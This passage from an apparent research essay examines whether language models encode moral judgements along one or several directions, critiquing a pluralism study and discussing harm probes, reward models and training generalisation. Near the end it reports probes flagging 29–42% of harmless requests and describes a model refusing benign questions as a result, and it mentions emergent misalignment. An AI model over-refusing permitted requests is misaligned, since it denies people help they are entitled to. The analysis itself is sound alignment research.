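Yu and colleagues present their findings as evidence for moral pluralism and against harm-based monism, a rival theory in psychology. Monists such as Schein and Gray argue that people condemn betrayal, disobedience and other wrongs because they perceive harm to someone. According to Yu and colleagues, language models instead separate moral content into "multiple, irreducible geometric dimensions".

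The method makes some separation almost inevitable, because groups of texts about different subjects nearly always have different average activations. It would also produce five distinct directions for five hobbies, such as gardening and football. The test on Reddit posts doesn't remove this problem, since people had labelled the posts with the same five categories.

A monist can also accept that a model distinguishes betrayal from blasphemy. The hypothetical harm model separates violence from fraud, yet its refusals depend on a single dimension. Separable directions are therefore compatible with both theories.

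The details don't clearly favour either side. Reblitz-Richardson's moral foundations had more in common with each other than did non-moral concepts with matched neutral sentences, and a monist could interpret the common part as harm. Yu and colleagues checked whether it might just be negative emotion, and found no consistent difference between the moral and conventional scenarios using a word-based sentiment tool. But the tool rated the care scenarios as nearly neutral on average, at −0.07, although they describe people treating others badly, so it probably misses much of their emotional content. The moral directions were also unreliable in some models. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, posts about a foundation scored lower along its direction than posts without moral content in 33% of layers, averaged over the five foundations. Instruction tuning reduced this to 4%.

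A better test would look at how the model reaches its judgements. Researchers could write scenarios in which somebody breaks a promise to a dead friend or secretly desecrates a flag, and nobody is hurt. They would then weaken the model's representation of harm to a victim and check whether the model still condemned these acts. Monism predicts that the condemnation would lessen, as it would for cruelty, while pluralism predicts that it would mostly remain. Even then, the result would be about a model trained on human writing, and people may write about loyalty and harm as separate subjects regardless of what drives their moral judgements.

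### A simple readout of a complicated judgement

Even if a model stores its moral verdicts along one direction, the verdicts may not be simple to compute. The small networks above had to output whether an even or odd number of four bits were on. The answer is a single bit, but knowing any three of the inputs doesn't help predict it, so a network has to combine all four.

Moral judgements can depend on many more considerations. Suppose a verdict on taking someone's medicine depends on ten yes/no questions, such as whether the owner agreed, whether the owner needs it and whether someone will die without it. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cases. There are therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for labelling each case "acceptable" or "wrong", and specifying an arbitrary one takes 1,024 bits. Yet each rule produces a one-bit answer, which a model can store along one direction. Real moral rules are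 surely more regular than arbitrary ones, but we can't infer how much more regular from the dimension of the answer.

This weakens the arguments from low dimension to easy learning. The reward models that Millidge mentions can be a single linear layer because the language model underneath has already done most of the computation. Similarly, Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations assumes the features are already known. If one of them is "harm", the bound doesn't include learning to recognise harm.

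The best reply is that later training doesn't have to repeat that work. A language model learns a great deal about harm by predicting text. If it already has a direction that sorts all 1,024 cases correctly, a single labelled case is enough to show which end means "wrong". Complicated values could then be easy to instil, because training only has to connect the model's behaviour to a judgement it can already make.

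There is good evidence that such directions exist before safety training and survive it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on base models from four families. The probes worked about as well on two later versions, a chat model and a reasoning model, even though later training had rotated the harm direction by up to 35 degrees.

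But the readily available direction may not be quite the right one. On an independent set of prompts, the same probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. A model that used this direction to learn when to refuse would learn quickly, but it might also refuse a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. If the direction misjudged 5% of the 1,024 medicine cases, training would have to correct about 51 exceptions, and a single labelled case would reveal none of them.

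How much an available direction helps therefore depends on how training generalises. Emergent misalignment suggests that a small amount of narrow training can shift behaviour broadly. But Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If Claude has a general direction for good conduct available, that training doesn't reliably use it.
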